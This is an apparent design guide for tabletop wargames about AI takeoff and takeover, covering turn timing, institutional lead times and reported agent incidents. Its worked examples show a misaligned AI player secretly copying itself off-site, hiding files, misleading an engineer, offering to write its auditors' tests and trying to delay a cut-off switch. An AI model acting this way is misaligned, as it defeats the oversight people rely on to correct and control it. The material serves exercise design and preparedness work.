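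An AI that can always react can never be surprised, so the facilitator should allow a reaction only if the AI has some way of learning the news and its response works inside computers. One reaction per turn is probably enough. If a government has already installed a cut-off switch that needs no message, it would still catch the AI unprepared. With two AI players, such as an American and a Chinese one, each reaction can set off another, so the facilitator should stop after one exchange and decide where it leads.

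### More people and more time for one AI

A single person playing an AI can't follow several schemes at once, so some games split the role among several players. In The Treacherous Turn, each player typically controls one of the AI's specialisations. The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* (2023) describes an introductory scenario in which the AI is skilled in physical, agentic and epistemic theory, which roughly cover how objects, other agents and knowledge work. It has no digital theory, but many of the obstacles are digital, so it can get stuck despite its other skills.

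A group playing the AI can handle more tasks than one person, but it decides more slowly because its members have to debate the plan. Copies of a model that share a goal could agree in moments. Splitting up the AI's tasks, so that each player submits orders without asking the others, avoids the debate, but two players might then work against each other.

Portraying one AI this well also takes a lot of playing time. *AI takeover tabletop RPG*, a call for people to test The Treacherous Turn, scheduled sessions of three to four hours with follow-ups a week later. An afternoon exercise with five teams can't spend that much time on the AI.

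Disagreement among the AI's players is realistic if they portray different AIs. In the session where China sought a pause, AIs with different system prompts (standing instructions given to an AI before it starts work) often conflicted. During a power struggle at an American company, it mattered who was physically at the computers writing those prompts. In principle there were thousands or millions of AI factions, but one person involved in the game estimated that the five largest controlled about 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. One to four AI players is therefore a reasonable number, with the facilitator handling the small factions.

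The people playing the AI side also need to know what they represent. The Endgame put three people on a team called "The AI", and some of the testers weren't sure whether the team was a superintelligence or a group of criminals using a powerful model.

A larger crowd could represent the copies more literally. One reader of a plan for a successor to The Endgame suggested that an online audience play the AI, because its members could work together and do far more than the people in the room. An audience of 500 could examine more options than one player, but voting would take time, anyone watching could leak the plan to the human teams, and the most popular idea may not be the best one. A panel of five people in a private chat, with one making the final choice, would keep much of the benefit.

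Extra planning time can represent a small part of the AI's faster thinking. If the human teams get 20 minutes per turn to deliberate, an AI thinking 50 times faster should get nearly 17 hours. No player will do that, but the organiser can send the AI's player the opening situation a day early. An evening of preparation, perhaps three hours, is nearly twice the 100 minutes that each human team gets in a five-turn session. Advance plans become outdated as soon as the other teams do something unexpected, so the AI's player should list things worth having, such as a secret copy or a loyal official, and wait until the game to decide how to get each one. Playing in two sessions a week apart, as The Treacherous Turn's testers did, would let the AI's player plan the second half knowing how the first went.

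### Help from language models

Language models can supply ideas faster than any player, and a wargame at George Mason University in Virginia gives some evidence of how useful that is. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how nine former officials and other specialists played a committee of senior US national security officials during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait in December 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 played all nine roles on a separate committee. Both committees received the same briefing and news over three turns of about 40 minutes, and a team of staff playing China responded to each separately.

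GPT-4 covered nearly everything a policymaker might consider, including evacuation plans, humanitarian aid, public messaging and, later, the debris from a destroyed satellite. The human committee focused on the most pressing issues and made a few large decisions, such as having the navy escort merchant ships through the strait. Afterwards the players said that if staff or an AI assistant had suggested some of GPT-4's other ideas, they would probably have considered and often adopted them.

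GPT-4's decisions differed from the human committee's much more in range than in number. In the published lists, the committee made seven decisions every turn, while GPT-4 made eight, eight and eleven. So a designer who wants an AI player to resemble a real AI could raise the number of orders and also require them to cover different fields, with no more than one each on hacking, persuasion, money and research.

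GPT-4 was also unreliable. In the first turn it ranked the goals of only four of its nine officials, and it ignored other questions, which the staff chose not to repeat. After the stranded ship that had started the crisis could sail again, GPT-4 still put the safety of US servicemembers first, while the human committee had moved on to longer-term aims. Current models are far more capable, so those failures are weak evidence of what a model would do today, but they are a good reason to test the prompts before the session.

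In an exercise, a person should probably still choose the AI's orders. The person playing the AI tells a model what the AI wants and knows, gets ten possible routes in under a minute, and picks two that fit the story. Some of the human players at George Mason suspected that safeguards built into GPT-4 had made it cautious, and a model may likewise refuse to help plan a takeover, or suggest only mild versions of one.

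Even when language models play without humans, long turns can keep the AI side slow. In *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek each play the company that made them, and a panel of judges updates the world after every turn. Each turn covers a year, so although the models can answer in seconds, they can act only once per simulated year.

A more recent wargame at the same university deliberately limited what the AI could do. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an AI that played Russia in an Arctic conflict with NATO. The AI had to make one unified national decision instead of taking separate actions in each field, within limits meant to reflect real strategic constraints. Requiring a single decision suits a model that plays a government, but it would remove the advantage the exercise is supposed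 to show if the model plays an AI with thousands of copies.

### Results that the facilitator declares

None of these rules gives the AI's player better-than-human judgement, so Adler's problem remains. The facilitator can compensate by letting the player name a goal without a method. For example, the player writes, "I want the company's head of security to trust me more than his own staff." The facilitator decides how likely an AI of that ability would be to succeed, rolls dice and announces the result.

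This is the only rule that fully represents better planning, and it depends most on the facilitator's opinions. A facilitator who believes that a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything will grant every request. In the session where China sought a pause, the AIs won largely through persuasion. One participant concluded that AIs could take over this way early on, when they are very good at persuasion but not yet superhuman in general, by exploiting any conflict between people. Even an AI that follows its developer's written rules could become dangerous if it persuaded the people who revise them. But the same participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises.

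The facilitator can at least make the AI's player describe what other people would see. For the head of security, that might be longer conversations with the AI, fewer meetings with his deputies and a strange hiring decision. The player doesn't have to explain why the persuasion works, but the other teams get evidence of it and can discuss afterwards whether they would have noticed.

It also helps to write down, before the session, what the AI can do at each stage of the story and its rough odds of success. For example, an AI that equals the best human programmers might have a 20 per cent chance of winning over a suspicious official, and a superintelligence an 80 per cent chance. Nobody knows the right numbers, but writing them down lets a player who thinks 80 per cent is absurd object before the AI's victory depends on it.

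### One month in four AI steps

The following turn combines AI-only steps, limited access to messages and odds of being noticed. It simulates four weeks in 30 minutes. The teams are the US government, a leading AI company, the Chinese government and the company's misaligned AI, which wants a secret copy of itself outside the company.

Each human team submits two orders at the start and holds one emergency order, which it may use only after learning something new. The AI acts in weekly steps and gets two orders per step, at most one of which may need a person's cooperation. Over the month, the AI has eight orders, while the three human teams together have six ordinary orders and up to three emergency ones. The facilitator puts the chance that someone notices an order at 10 per cent if it stays inside computers and 20 per cent if it involves a person.

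After four minutes of briefing, the human teams have ten minutes to write their orders. The government orders an audit of the AI to begin in week three. A second facilitator then runs the AI's steps, at three minutes each, while the other teams negotiate. After every step, each team gets a slip of paper, and most read "nothing unusual". The last four minutes are for the results.

| Week | The AI's two orders | What people notice | What the human side does |
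|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the company's messages and learns of the audit; persuades a manager to widen its access to servers | Nothing | Government hires auditors |
| 2 | Starts copying itself to servers that few people use; asks a contractor to rent others outside the company | An engineer sees unexplained network traffic | Company uses its emergency order to block the traffic, which takes three days |
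| 3 | Reads about the block and hides the files it has copied; gives the engineer a false explanation | Nothing | Block takes effect; auditors arrive |
| 4 | Looks for a way round the block; offers to help the auditors write their tests | Nothing | Contractor is still waiting for a signature |

At the end of the month, the AI has an incomplete copy it can't use and no servers outside the company. The company believes it has fixed a network fault. In the next turn, the company has to decide whether to mention the fault to the auditors, who are considering the AI's offer to help write their tests.

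The AI's speed helped it in week three, when it read the company's order and reacted before the block took effect. If the company had given that order in person, the AI would have kept copying until the connection failed, leaving the files where the engineer could find them. Its speed didn't help with the contractor, who needed a signature.

Every extra step also increased the AI's risk of being noticed. The chance of getting through one step unnoticed is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, and over four steps it falls to 27 per cent. A cautious AI player may therefore pass in some weeks, and the rules have to allow this so that they don't force a patient schemer to act recklessly.

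Under equal turns with simultaneous orders, the AI would have written two orders at the start of the month, perhaps for the copying and the request to the contractor, before it knew about the audit. The company would have heard about the traffic, if at all, at the end of the month, when the copy was finished. The short steps gave the AI more chances to act, but they were also the company's only chance to interrupt.

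Four steps in a month are enough for the AI to react three times before the human teams write their next orders, which is the effect that matters for the story. With more steps, the twelve minutes would have to be extended or the AI's player would have no time to think. It is better for two people to share the role, with one planning the next step while the other deals with the facilitator.

### Whether the extra speed decides the outcome

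One objection is that these rules determine the outcome in advance. If the AI gets eight orders and the government gets two, an AI victory may show only that the designer gave the AI more orders, and people who doubted the danger would have no reason to change their minds.

Giving both sides equal orders also builds in an assumption, so if the humans contain a superintelligence under that rule, it is weak evidence that real governments could. The game designer who drafted the successor to The Endgame thinks starting humanity and the AI on a level playing field would be boring and unhelpful. In that draft, the AI's players begin almost as spectators, gain new powers as companies release better models, and become virtually unstoppable at the highest level.

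That plan makes early human decisions count for more than later ones. *More Thoughts on the Human-AGI War* makes a similar claim about the real world, that people can make a number of moves before a powerful AI exists to answer them, and should assume they will get no others. Someone who accepts this will want several early turns in which the AI does very little, followed by a few in which it is far faster than everyone else. If the humans lose, they can review how they used their head start. Someone who thinks the need for computing power and human cooperation will hold AIs back should want a smaller late advantage. The objection about rigging is largely a disagreement over how strong those limits are, and an exercise can't settle it.

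The reported games don't fit either complaint neatly. In one AI Futures session, a cautious and competent US government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the session where China sought the pause, the AIs won. In another tabletop exercise, the AIs were all misaligned but declined to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligence. At George Mason, the China team backed down when the human committee made a few forceful decisions, but seized two Taiwanese islands when GPT-4 gave longer lists of milder ones. Each of these is a single game, and the American staff who played China at George Mason had heard some of the human committee's discussions. None of the games varied how much the AI was allowed to do while keeping everything else the same. But in each, what the players wanted and whom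 they could persuade seems to have mattered at least as much as how many things they could do.

A fast AI doesn't have to be hostile. In Adler's session, the players rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and his character ended up preferring its own survival to doing right by humanity. With a luckier roll, an equally fast AI might have spent its extra orders checking its successor for hidden goals or helping the government write an inspection plan. Rolling in secret leaves the human teams unsure whether the AI's speed is a threat or their best resource, as real officials would be.

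The designer should state before play how long the AI needs for each useful move, and set the number of AI steps accordingly. The worked month assumes about a week per move. A designer who thinks three days is enough would use nine steps. The write-up can then report that an AI acting once a week had an incomplete copy when the auditors arrived, and readers who expect a faster AI can judge how much of that result would still hold.

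## Keeping human institutions at human speed

In the month when the AI moved in weekly steps, it had to wait for a contractor's signature, but the government faced no similar delay. It ordered an audit, hired auditors and had them inside the company by the third week. A real government might still have been deciding which department should pay for them.

Players make institutions act too fast because three people at one table can agree in ten minutes. At a compression ratio of 4,320 to 1, ten minutes stands for a month, which may be long enough for a president to reach a decision. But the players' discussion leaves out the work before and after the decision. Officials first have to discover that something has happened and persuade their superiors that it matters, and afterwards other people have to carry out the order. In most exercises, players learn what has happened from the briefing,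 and their orders have taken effect by the next one.

Short emergencies produce the opposite error when players take half an hour over a decision that real officials would have ten minutes to make. Players are also awake, sitting together and expecting trouble, while real officials might spend the whole ten minutes trying to reach each other. A session that makes a government act too quickly over a quarter can therefore also let it deliberate too much in a crisis lasting one evening.

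### How long it takes to notice

Two incidents in the summer of 2026, both involving OpenAI's agents, have dates precise enough to calibrate an exercise.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to the weekend of 11 July. Software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* lists what followed. The agents gained administrator control of several Hugging Face computer clusters in under 13 hours. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack, not knowing that the agents were its own. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating a break-in on its own network, and the next day it asked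 Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI took nine days to learn what its own agents had done, even though it had the records. It published its first statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

The Australian government took much longer to find out. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got round the access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the date as 18 June, citing the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages the government later released, puts it between four and five in the morning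 on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in California.

| Australian date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old test and training runs | at most 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email | 84 |
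| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the national signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 18 September | The responsible minister holds a formal meeting with the agency | 91 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears | 92 |

Australian officials account for only the last nine of the 92 days. Some of those passed over a weekend, because staff read the email on a Friday afternoon and began checking the claim on Monday. For the first 83 days, no official knew there was anything to decide. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese wants investigators to find out why the government's own systems missed the breach.

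In a typical exercise, the facilitator would announce that an AI had broken into a government website, and the president would respond in the same turn. At the Medicare pace, news of a breach on the first day of a three-month turn would reach the head of government just as the turn ended. The facilitator should leave the breach out of that turn's public news and tell the government about it at the start of the next turn.

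The gap of at least 29 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email should be handled differently, because how soon to tell a government is partly a company's choice. The company's players should make that choice. Suppose the exercise uses five-week turns and an AI breaks into a government system on 1 March. The company finds out on 24 April, after the 54 days given in the table. If its players report the breach at once, the president hears nine days later, on 3 May, and can respond when the next turn begins on 10 May. If they wait 29 days, the president hears on 1 June and can't respond until 14 June. Waiting gives the company an extra turn before the president can respond, and the government's players may never learn that it waited.

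Two incidents at one company are weak evidence for any number. People know about them because somebody noticed, so the typical delay for an AI that hides its tracks is probably longer. Companies also learn from such incidents. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and that work will pause automatically if the problem isn't resolved. A facilitator could set the delay at half an hour for a company with this kind of monitoring and several weeks for one without it.

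### Reports that arrive late or incomplete

Even a prompt report may be wrong or leave out what matters most. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how the public account of the July attack changed. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July mentioned access to limited internal datasets and some service credentials. On 27 July, a longer reconstruction added a detailed timeline and findings about customers' content. Later edits corrected how long the attack had lasted, and on 30 July the company corrected its account of which outside parties were involved. The full technical reports came on 26 August, when OpenAI published 37 pages and two independent research groups published 91 more, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

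Few designers would have listed AI refusals as a cause of delay. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with two of Anthropic's AI models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used a Chinese model without those restrictions.

A facilitator can reproduce this by writing the true account of an event first and then handing it over in pieces. From the first slip, the government might learn that somebody has used stolen credentials to read a few internal files. Two simulated weeks later, a second slip adds that the intruder was an AI agent, and a third corrects the name of the company the agent came from. Orders based on the first slip stay in force until somebody withdraws them. Hugging Face's first notice was cautious and incomplete, which suggests that facilitators should mainly withhold facts and rarely give false ones.

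Reports can also carry a misleading label. Services Australia marked the portal breach "low" in impact when it passed the news upwards. Eight days later the prime minister expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive. In an exercise, facilitators can test whether players read reports closely by handing them a slip marked "low impact" along with four others, whereas a dramatic announcement would not test this.

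### Lead times

Most designers will have to guess many of their lead times, but they can take some from the historical record. Information Age gives the times for the Australian agency. For legislation, the dates of real laws are enough. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with most of its duties starting later. A California senator introduced SB 53, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, in January 2025. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is an example of a channel between rival governments. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two sides took until June 1963 to agree on it and until the end of August to get it working.

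| Action | Real case | Time taken | In eight-week turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert a company's staff to a misbehaving agent | OpenAI's new rule (CyberScoop) | 30 minutes, as a target | 0 |
| Take a government website offline after confirming a flaw | Medicare portal (Information Age) | the same day | 0 |
| Get a government agency and a foreign company's security team on one call | Australia and OpenAI, September 2026 (Information Age) | 5 days | less than 1 |
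| Publish a full technical account of an incident | Hugging Face attack (Fortune) | about 6 weeks | less than 1 |
| Connect a direct line between governments that have agreed to one | Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | 10 weeks | just over 1 |
| Agree on the line and connect it | the same hotline, from the missile crisis | 10 months | 5 to 6 |
| Pass a state AI law and bring it into force | California's SB 53 | 12 months | 6 to 7 |
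| Pass an AI law across many countries | EU AI Act | 39 months | about 21 |

How long an institution takes depends on whether somebody already has the authority to act. Services Australia could switch off its own website without permission, while the EU had to create the powers it wanted. Before ruling on an order, the facilitator can ask whether the team could do this today, needs another party's agreement, or needs a new law. The answers correspond roughly to days, months and years.

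In the nine-month exercise with five eight-week turns, a legislature starting from nothing would not finish a law at any speed in the table, so a player who orders one in the first turn wastes the order unless a bill is already on its way. The designer should therefore decide which bills are pending when the story opens. Australia is a good model. According to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language report that cites the Australian broadcaster ABC, the government plans to introduce an AI safety bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. On that schedule, a law could follow the OpenAI agent's breach of a government portal within about nine months, largely because ministers had already made AI safety a priority. A player government with a bill at that stage could order its passage in the first turn and have the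 law by the fourth or fifth.

Players should see the lead times for laws, inspections and buildings before the session, because real officials know roughly how long such things take. The facilitator should keep secret how long incidents take to be noticed, since nobody can plan around an incident they haven't discovered. Because real projects also miss their dates, the facilitator can roll a die when a team gives an order, halving the listed time on a 1 or 2, keeping it on a 3 or 4 and doubling it on a 5 or 6. This makes lead times about 17 per cent longer on average and stops players from timing a law to the day.

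### Approvals and limits on actions

If lead times are the only limit, a team can order anything and wait for it, but real leaders also need other people to agree. Intelligence Rising applies this to government attempts to nationalise an AI company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the facilitator may require extra checks for the US team, such as one for opposition in Congress and another for the company's legal challenges. The Chinese team usually has an easier time.

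A designer can list the few approvals that each kind of order needs. If an inspection programme needs consent from three bodies, each with an 80 per cent chance of giving it, the programme goes ahead about half the time. Approvals also add time, especially if a team seeks them one after another. A two-week legal review, a three-week budget review and a six-week committee hearing take 11 weeks in sequence but only six if they all run at once. Where another player holds the approval, the facilitator should let the teams negotiate instead of using dice.

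Besides slowing each order down with approvals, a game can limit how many orders a team gives. Intelligence Rising allows each team two "policy actions" per turn to make attention scarce. These actions can be anything the players think of. With two-year turns, a government gets about one major action a year.

That limit is hard to match to real governments. In the two weeks after OpenAI's email, Australia took a website offline, set up a task force and complained to OpenAI's chief executive. An Intelligence Rising team can order a law and see the result at the end of the turn, while the EU AI Act would have needed nearly two turns. Player governments therefore do fewer things than real ones and finish the large ones too quickly. A fairer limit might cover only decisions that need the president's or prime minister's personal attention, and let departments continue existing work without spending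 an action.

### What Intelligence Rising found, and how much came from its rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A main finding was that government policy is "reactive and slow". Government players struggled to think of inventive regulation and mostly responded to problems that new AI products had already caused. Even when companies were close to AI that would transform society, some government players were still working on misinformation or data governance. The game's measure of global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

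Governments' slowness in the game comes partly from its design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they built it so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments act early. They also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, so that players would feel how quickly things might change. Each advance can bring ready-made "concerns", such as mass unemployment, which lower stability if nobody deals with them. A government that gets two actions while companies release several new technologies will usually fall behind, whoever plays it. The designers later judged their fast timeline surprisingly accurate, which supports their assumption about AI but not their assumption about governments.

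The rules explain less of the finding that governments react instead of planning. Players were limited to two actions, but they could use both on something forward-looking, and most didn't. In some games a government took strong safety measures early and then moved on to other goals, although it still had the same two actions. The list of concerns on the screen may still have encouraged players to work through it instead of planning.

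In 2023 the designers gave players a "policy tree" based on research into governing advanced AI, which might have helped those who ran out of ideas. The study left out games that used it, though they could have helped to separate these explanations. If governments with the tree planned ahead more often, lack of ideas would be a better explanation than lack of actions.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the observations and wrote the paper, and they say this pushed the stories in particular directions. They compared notes between games, so their impressions aren't independent. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America, and many already worried about AI. The researchers also describe the game as mainly a teaching tool. Its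 finding about governments is best read as what tends to happen when informed people play this game, and it adds little evidence about real governments for a reader who already knows how the rules treat them.

Any designer who adds lead times has the same problem. If the rules prevent any law from arriving within nine months, the exercise will show legislation coming too late because the designer assumed it would. The real durations in the table support that assumption for ordinary times, but governments might use AI to draft laws faster, or rely on emergency powers. Players should be able to argue for a shorter lead time if they give up something in return, such as their other action that turn or the support of a coalition partner.

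### A hard clock for emergencies

In an emergency, the facilitator needs to limit thinking time instead. Suppose an AI is copying itself to an outside server and will finish in 90 minutes. The company's monitoring system alerts staff after 30 minutes, and they need another 20 to reach the chief executive, who then has 40 minutes to decide whether to cut the connection.

The facilitator sets a visible timer for no more than those 40 minutes, and probably about 15, since the players don't have to find a phone number or explain the basics to a colleague. The timer starts before anyone reads the alert. Each question to the facilitator takes a minute off the timer, because somebody in the story has to find the answer. One player can wait in the corridor for the first five minutes to represent the person nobody can reach.

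The facilitator should also announce what happens if the timer runs out. Under the rule OpenAI adopted after the July attack, unresolved problems pause the work, so a company with that rule stops automatically when its leaders can't agree, while in a company without it the copying finishes. Players who learn this during a crisis may wish they had chosen a rule earlier.

The day and hour of an incident also matter. The attack on Hugging Face came on a weekend, and the email to Services Australia arrived at 2.42 am. The facilitator can roll for the day of the week and the hour, and shorten the timer if the alert comes on a Sunday night.

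### What RAND's officials wanted before the crisis

The best evidence on what people would miss in such an emergency comes from RAND's exercises on a rogue-AI scenario called Robot Insurgency. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The discussions ran at roughly the speed of a real meeting, since a committee of cabinet members might well spend an hour on each of the two turns. The exercise compressed time between the turns, when a week of staff work, including the search for the attacker, took place without being played out.

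A week was a reasonable guess at how long it would take to identify the attacker. Hugging Face took at most five days after the weekend it was attacked to announce that AI agents were responsible, and OpenAI took nine to realise that the agents were its own. A worldwide attack would draw far more investigators, but they would have much more to investigate.

In the first turn, participants' advice depended on who they thought was behind the cyberattack. If it was China, they wanted to move forces to deter it around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China, and if it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They couldn't do all of this at once, so both waiting for an answer and guessing were risky. Some looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as protecting military communications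 and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A facilitator who wants to create this dilemma has to keep the attacker's identity out of the first briefing.

They also doubted that their orders would work. Participants in every run wanted to shut down vulnerable robots and infrastructure, but they didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off. Private companies own most of these systems, and some of the robots would come from abroad. Without a better list, participants fell back on the government's standard categories of critical infrastructure. In a looser exercise, a president could have ordered all the robots shut down and heard in the next briefing that somebody had done it. The facilitator should ask who would call whom to carry out such an order.

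Participants most wanted preparation, including a response plan, a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, and backup systems for essential services. In one run, they also said they would need a secure way to communicate, because a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications. In every run, they thought it would help to have a private channel to Beijing before the crisis, because diplomatic channels would be hard to set up in the time available. Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly recommend that governments prepare the legal option of nationalisation now, with safeguards, so that leaders don't have to improvise it.

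These are the views of 50 people over four sessions, and the researchers changed the scenario slightly between sessions. Only 17 were current or former officials, 11 of them in the final session. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. To test whether preparation would help, and how much, Smith and colleagues suggest giving future groups some of the capabilities these groups asked for, such as quick attribution.

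An exercise that starts before the crisis can make players choose whether to prepare. In the first turn, the US government can give one order on AI, without knowing which crisis is coming. It could agree on a direct line to Beijing, draft an emergency plan or send inspectors to a company. If both sides agree on the line in the first turn, it is working by the end of the second. When an AI starts spreading in the fourth turn, the US team can then use the line to talk to the Chinese players while the 15-minute timer runs. If there is no line, the team sends a message to a public inbox, and the facilitator rolls to see when anybody reads it.

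## A five-hour exercise scheduled from start to finish

The following schedule, invented for illustration, fits months of simulated events into 300 minutes, from 1 pm to 6 pm. The exercise tests whether a government can still change course as AI systems take over AI research. The number of months covered by the earlier turns determines whether a direct line to Beijing exists when the emergency timer starts.

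Fourteen people play. The US government, the leading American AI company, the Chinese government and a group of European governments have three players each, and two people together play the company's most capable AI. Three staff run the session: a facilitator, a second facilitator who supports the AI's players, and a timekeeper.

| Time | Stage | Progress multiplier | Simulated period | Compression ratio | One minute in the room stands for |
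|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Briefing (25 minutes) | – | – | – | – |
| 1.25 | Turn 1 | 2 | 6 months, from 1 March 2027 | about 7,500 | 5 days |
| 2.00 | Turn 2 | 3 | 4 months, from 1 September | about 5,000 | 3½ days |
| 2.35 | Turn 3 | 4 | 3 months, from 1 January 2028 | about 3,750 | 2½ days |
| 3.10 | Break (15 minutes) | – | – | – | – |
| 3.25 | Turn 4 | 10 | 5 weeks, from 1 April | about 1,440 | 1 day |
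| 4.00 | Turn 5 | 25 | 2 weeks, from 6 May | about 580 | 10 hours |
| 4.35 | Turn 6 | 50 | 1 week, from 20 May | about 290 | 5 hours |
| 5.10 | Debrief (50 minutes) | – | – | – | – |

Each turn takes 35 minutes to play and covers twelve months of research at the pace without AI, as the equal-progress rule requires. The six turns cover research that would take six years without AI in a little under 15 calendar months. The compression ratio falls to about a twenty-sixth of its starting value because later turns cover less calendar time in the same 35 minutes.

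Thirteen of the 15 simulated months pass before the break. A government that wants an inspection agency in May, or anything else that takes a long time to set up, has to order it in the first 105 minutes of play, when the danger still seems distant.

The multiplier goes from 10 to 50 in seven weeks, compared with about three months in the *AI 2027* scenario. A designer who wants the scenario's pace can drop turn 1 and play the five-week turn twice. The story ends before the US election of November 2028, so the players don't have to handle a change of president. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players weren't good at switching quickly from a president of one party to one of the other.

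Each turn begins with 15 minutes of talks. Teams then have five minutes to write their orders, the staff take ten to work out the results, and the facilitator narrates them in five. Players deliberate for 20 of each turn's 35 minutes, or two hours over the whole session.

The briefing lasts only 25 minutes, so the scenario and role sheets should go out a week before the exercise. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* reports that one participant complained the animal organisations in Warsaw were "woefully underprepared" and may not have planned any strategy. In the briefing, the facilitator spends ten minutes on the state of the world and five on the rules. The teams use the last ten to agree on their goals, while the AI's players roll dice in private to determine the AI's goals.

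### An early turn: March to September 2027

When the story opens, the company's AI does much of the coding and has doubled the pace of research. Each human team writes two orders. The AI's players write only one, because nobody has given the AI much freedom yet.

| Team | Order | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Set up an office to inspect AI companies | 1 January 2028 |
| US government | Propose a direct line to Beijing | see below |
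| Chinese government | Accept the proposal | agreement on 1 September, line working on 10 November |
| Chinese government | Recruit an engineer at the company | die roll |
| Company | Build a data centre | 1 December |
| Company | Let the AI approve small changes to its own code | at once |
| European governments | Hire a shared team to test new models | 1 November |
| European governments | Ask the company for its safety test results | at once, if the company agrees |
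| AI | Ask for access to all the company's research code | die roll |

The European team first wanted a new AI law, but the lead-time sheet lists 39 months for one. The law would have arrived in June 2030, so the team asked for test results instead.

For most of these orders, the facilitator only has to enter a date on the project list. The facilitator rolls for the recruitment, which fails, and for the AI's request, which succeeds. The company's players agree to share the test results in return for a quicker permit for a European data centre. At 1.55 the facilitator moves the marker on the wall calendar to 1 September and narrates the half-year. The US government has used two orders, and neither has produced a result yet.

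### A late turn: 6 to 20 May 2028

The slow orders have now either arrived or come too late. On 6 May the project list reads as follows.

| Project | Ordered | Due | On 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct line to Beijing | turn 1 | 10 November 2027 | working |
| Company's data centre | turn 1 | 1 December 2027 | working |
| US inspection office | turn 1 | 1 January 2028 | working |
| Cut-off switch at the company's data centres | turn 4 | 20 May 2028 | two weeks left |
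| US bill on emergency powers over AI | turn 4 | 24 June 2028 | arrives four weeks after the story ends |

The separate research list shows a safety project equal to two years of human researchers' work. The company's AI began it on 1 April and should finish on 20 May. The switch, which needs electricians, takes the same seven weeks.

Each human team now has one ordinary order and one emergency order. Even one order a fortnight is generous compared with turn 1, when a government had two orders for six months, or one every 13 weeks. It is now acting more than six times as often. The higher rate is reasonable because leaders clear their diaries in a crisis, and a team with no orders could only watch.

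The AI's players can give four orders, spread over two AI-only steps of three minutes each. The second facilitator runs these steps while the lead facilitator rules on the human teams' orders, which leaves four of the ten minutes to combine the two sets of results.

In this turn, the US government sends inspectors to check whether the AI has tampered with its successor. They need four days to get in and ten to run their tests, so their report is due on 20 May, when the next turn opens. The direct line lets the Chinese players talk to the president during the 15 minutes, and they use it to propose that both countries stop their largest training runs for a month.

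In its first step, the AI reads about the inspection in the company's calendar. In its second, it asks an engineer to postpone the final test of the cut-off switch until June. The facilitator rolls, and the engineer refuses, so the switch will be ready on time. The engineer doesn't think the request is worth mentioning to anyone.

### Running the clock

The facilitator shouldn't also keep the time, because they will be reading orders when a phase runs out. The *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (Markley, 2015), a guide for staff at the US Army War College, makes the facilitator responsible for how long players spend on each issue. But most of the college's strategic games at the time were guided discussions in which the facilitator had no results to work out. A takeoff exercise needs a separate timekeeper who can end a negotiation in mid-sentence, even if the facilitator wants it to continue.

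Markley also recommends writing a separate agenda for the staff. In this exercise, the timekeeper would follow it to warn the teams at minute 10, end the talks at minute 15, close orders at minute 20, and tell the facilitator at minute 28 to stop ruling and prepare the narration.

The wall screen shows a countdown for the current phase, the dates the turn covers and the completion dates of all public projects. It leaves out anything a team could be hiding, including the company's multiplier and incidents nobody has noticed. Contrary Research shows its countdown on both the wall screen and each team's own device and turns it red for the last 15 seconds, but the game master starts each phase by hand. This gives a team time to finish a sentence, but if each of the four phases runs a minute over in all six turns, the delay totals 24 minutes, nearly half the length of the debrief.

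One person per team types its orders into a shared form, stating in no more than 30 words who acts, what they do and when they start. A team that misses the deadline loses its orders for the turn, but its existing projects continue. The form accepts orders from the start of the turn, so the facilitator can read early ones during the talks.

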